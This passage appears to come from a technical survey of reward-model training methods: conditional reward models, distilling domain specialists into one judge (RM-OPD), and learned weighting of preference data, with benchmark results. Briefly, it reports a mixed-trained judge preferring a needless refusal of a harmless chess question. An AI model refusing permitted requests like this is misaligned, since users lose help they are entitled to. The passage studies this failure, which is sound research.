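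Merging separately trained specialists avoids gradient conflict during training but does not resolve label conflict. If one specialist scores an answer above a refusal and another does the reverse, the merged model still gives each response a single score, and the merging weight helps determine which response scores higher.

### Stating the criterion in the prompt

A developer can also keep one model and one score but tell the model which standard to apply. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a conditional reward model that receives a different system prompt for each kind of preference. It was built from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it could use the system prompt to choose a standard.

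Naming the criterion in the prompt directly addresses the case where the model cannot identify the domain. In the earlier example with 70% helpfulness labels and 30% harmlessness labels, the lowest possible average loss was 0.61. With the criterion in the prompt, each input has only one label, so the loss can approach zero. The model can score the answer higher when the prompt names helpfulness and the refusal higher when it names harmlessness.

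The developer still has to choose a criterion each time the model scores a new response. The choice is obvious for a prompt from a mathematics dataset. When a request raises both values, the developer can run the reward model once with each criterion, but must then combine the two scores, as with separate models. The method also relies on the model continuing to follow the criterion after training, and the experiments on narrowly trained judges showed that this ability can weaken.

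### Distilling specialists into one judge

RM-OPD, which Su and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains specialists first and then teaches one judge to imitate them. The researchers collected about 25,000 preference pairs each for mathematics, code and safety. They applied the method to two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs (the DeepSeek base). The procedure has five steps:

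1. Train a specialist judge on each domain by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising badly formatted ones.
2. Freeze the specialists. Start a student from the original model and have it write eight judgments for each training prompt.
3. Send each judgment to the specialist for that prompt's domain. The specialist calculates the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
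4. Make a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave a lower one.
5. Reweight the domains so that each contributes equally to the update, however long its judgments are.

The signal in step 4 for each token is:

a = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1. If the specialist gives it 0.02, the signal is about −2.3. This signal can penalise a bad reasoning step even when the verdict is right, unlike a reward for the verdict alone.

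The specialists are also given a page of written criteria. The safety criteria, for example, count refusing a harmless request as a failure. The student has to learn to apply these criteria without being given them, and its prompt doesn't name the domain.

Su and colleagues compared the student with a judge trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture of pairs. These results are for the DeepSeek base, and each figure is an average over four benchmark subsets.

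| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Three specialists, each in its own domain | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Mixed training | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Distillation | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |

Mixed training did worse than the specialists in every domain, by 5.2 points in mathematics, 2.3 in code and 1.2 in safety. The distilled judge scored within a point of the specialists in mathematics and code and 2.2 points above the safety specialist.

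Distillation recovered less with the Qwen base. On the safety and mathematics subsets of *RewardBench 2*, mixed training averaged 61.61%, the specialists 73.76% and distillation 69.05%. The distilled judge nearly matched the safety specialist (84.0% against 84.7%) but trailed the mathematics specialist (54.1% against 62.8%). Across all 16 benchmark subsets, the averages were 71.5% for mixed training, 77.4% for the specialists and 75.4% for distillation.

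The written criteria raised the distilled judge's average by 1.70 points with the DeepSeek base, and the largest gain was in safety. They also lengthened its judgments from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning.

### Why mixed training fell short

With the DeepSeek base, the distilled judge comes close to all three specialists, even though it has the same size, starting model and judging prompt as the mixed judge. One set of 7 billion parameters can therefore hold all three skills, and the prompts contain enough information to tell the domains apart. Since limited capacity, hidden domains and conflicting labels cannot explain most of the mixed judge's shortfall, poor optimization is the remaining explanation.

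Su and colleagues also added the domains one at a time. A judge trained by the mixed method on mathematics alone scored 83.9% in mathematics. Adding code raised the mathematics score to 84.7%, and then adding safety lowered it by 2.96 points, to 81.8%. The same safety data raised accuracy on code by 1.3 points.

The researchers attribute the fall in mathematics to interference from safety, but interference does not account for the whole gap with the specialist. The mixed method's mathematics-only judge was already 3.0 points below the mathematics specialist, although both had trained only on mathematics. Different training settings or chance must explain those 3.0 points. The remaining 2.1 points appeared only after the researchers added code and safety.

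Part of the remaining loss could arise because the mixed judge trained on fewer mathematics pairs. If both judges trained for the same number of steps, the specialist processed about three times as many of these pairs. Training the mixed judge for three times as long would show whether the loss persists.

Unequal judgment lengths are another possible cause. Mathematics accounted for 63.3% of the tokens in the students' judgments, code for 22.0% and safety for 14.8%. To give each domain a third of the influence, step 5 multiplies their signals by about 0.53, 1.52 and 2.26 respectively. When Su and colleagues removed this reweighting, the distilled judge's accuracy fell by 3.43 points in code and 2.48 in safety but barely changed in mathematics.

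These drops are larger than the mixed judge's shortfalls in code and safety. If token shares matter as much in mixed training, their imbalance could explain all of the judge's apparent interference in those domains. But the researchers tested reweighting only with distillation. In addition, about 70% of the drop in code comes from *JudgeBench*, where the two versions differed by only seven of 73 pairs.

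Imbalance cannot explain the loss in mathematics, which had the largest share of the tokens. The evidence for interference is stronger here. With mathematics alone, distillation beat the mixed method by 0.2 points. Its lead grew to 2.3 points when both methods added code and to 4.3 when they added safety. More detailed feedback therefore made little difference in a single domain but helped more with each added domain.

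In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. The mixed judge preferred a refusal that praised sportsmanship, while the distilled judge preferred the answer with chess advice. The mixed judge seems to have learned to react to alarming words, as many small reward models do.

Outside the training domains, the distilled judge beat the mixed judge on some tasks but not all. On ordinary chat, the distilled judge scored 60.98%, slightly above the untrained model, while the mixed judge scored slightly below it. The distilled judge led the mixed judge by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but trailed it by 65.0% to 67.7% at comparing creative writing in pairs.

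The method takes more compute than mixed training because it requires three specialists as well as the student. It also needs each specialist's token probabilities, which rules out most commercial judges. The student can copy a specialist's mistakes. Each prompt also goes to only one specialist, so a request for code that breaks into a network might go to the code specialist and get no feedback on safety.

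The experiment provides little evidence about conflicts between values. Its safety data contain both harmful requests and harmless ones that should be answered, so all three specialists can be right at once. If a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist judged the same request in opposite ways, a student given no indication of which standard to use could not imitate both.

### Weighting the training data

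A team can also keep an ordinary reward model and change how much each training pair counts. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn these weights from a small, trusted target set. Their October 2026 method repeats four steps:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every training pair.
2. Train the reward model for a stretch on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, and measure its loss on the target set.
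3. Calculate how the target loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more. This requires tracing the effect of the weight through every training step in the stretch.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that would lower the target loss, and reduce the others, to zero if necessary.

For a single small gradient descent step, the calculation in step 3 depends on the inner product of the pair's gradient and the target's, so pairs that conflict with the target lose weight. But Driss and colleagues found that looking only one or a few steps ahead worked much worse than tracing the effect over many steps. This is further evidence that gradient conflict at one moment is a poor guide to a pair's eventual effect.

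In their main test, the training data were about 156,000 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The target was a separate set of preferences about mathematics, science and code. Without weighting, the loss on held-out target pairs was 0.6631, barely better than the 0.6931 of a model that gives both answers a 50% probability. Weighting lowered the loss to 0.5572, raising the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct choice from about 52% to 57%.

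Weighting also reversed a case of harmful mixing. A reward model trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs did better than one trained on those pairs plus 110,000 labelled by Gemini, but a model trained on the weighted mixture did better than one trained on either source alone. When the researchers added comparisons from suspected bots in another test, weighting undid the damage in almost every mixture.

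Target data can be more useful for choosing weights than for training. In tests with several budgets of target pairs, using 250 pairs to learn the weights and the rest for training always gave a lower test loss than training on all the pairs.

Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but a team can do it on a small model. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. This is more encouraging than the vision experiments, in which affinities between tasks changed almost completely with the size of the network. A simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text gave results similar to those from the learned weights, and it also worked on new pairs.

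The weights favour whatever the target set contains. A reward model tuned for science questions may get worse at ordinary chat or safety, because its target loss doesn't include those errors. A developer who needs all three could put examples of each in the target set, but their proportions would then determine how much accuracy the method gives up in one domain to improve another.
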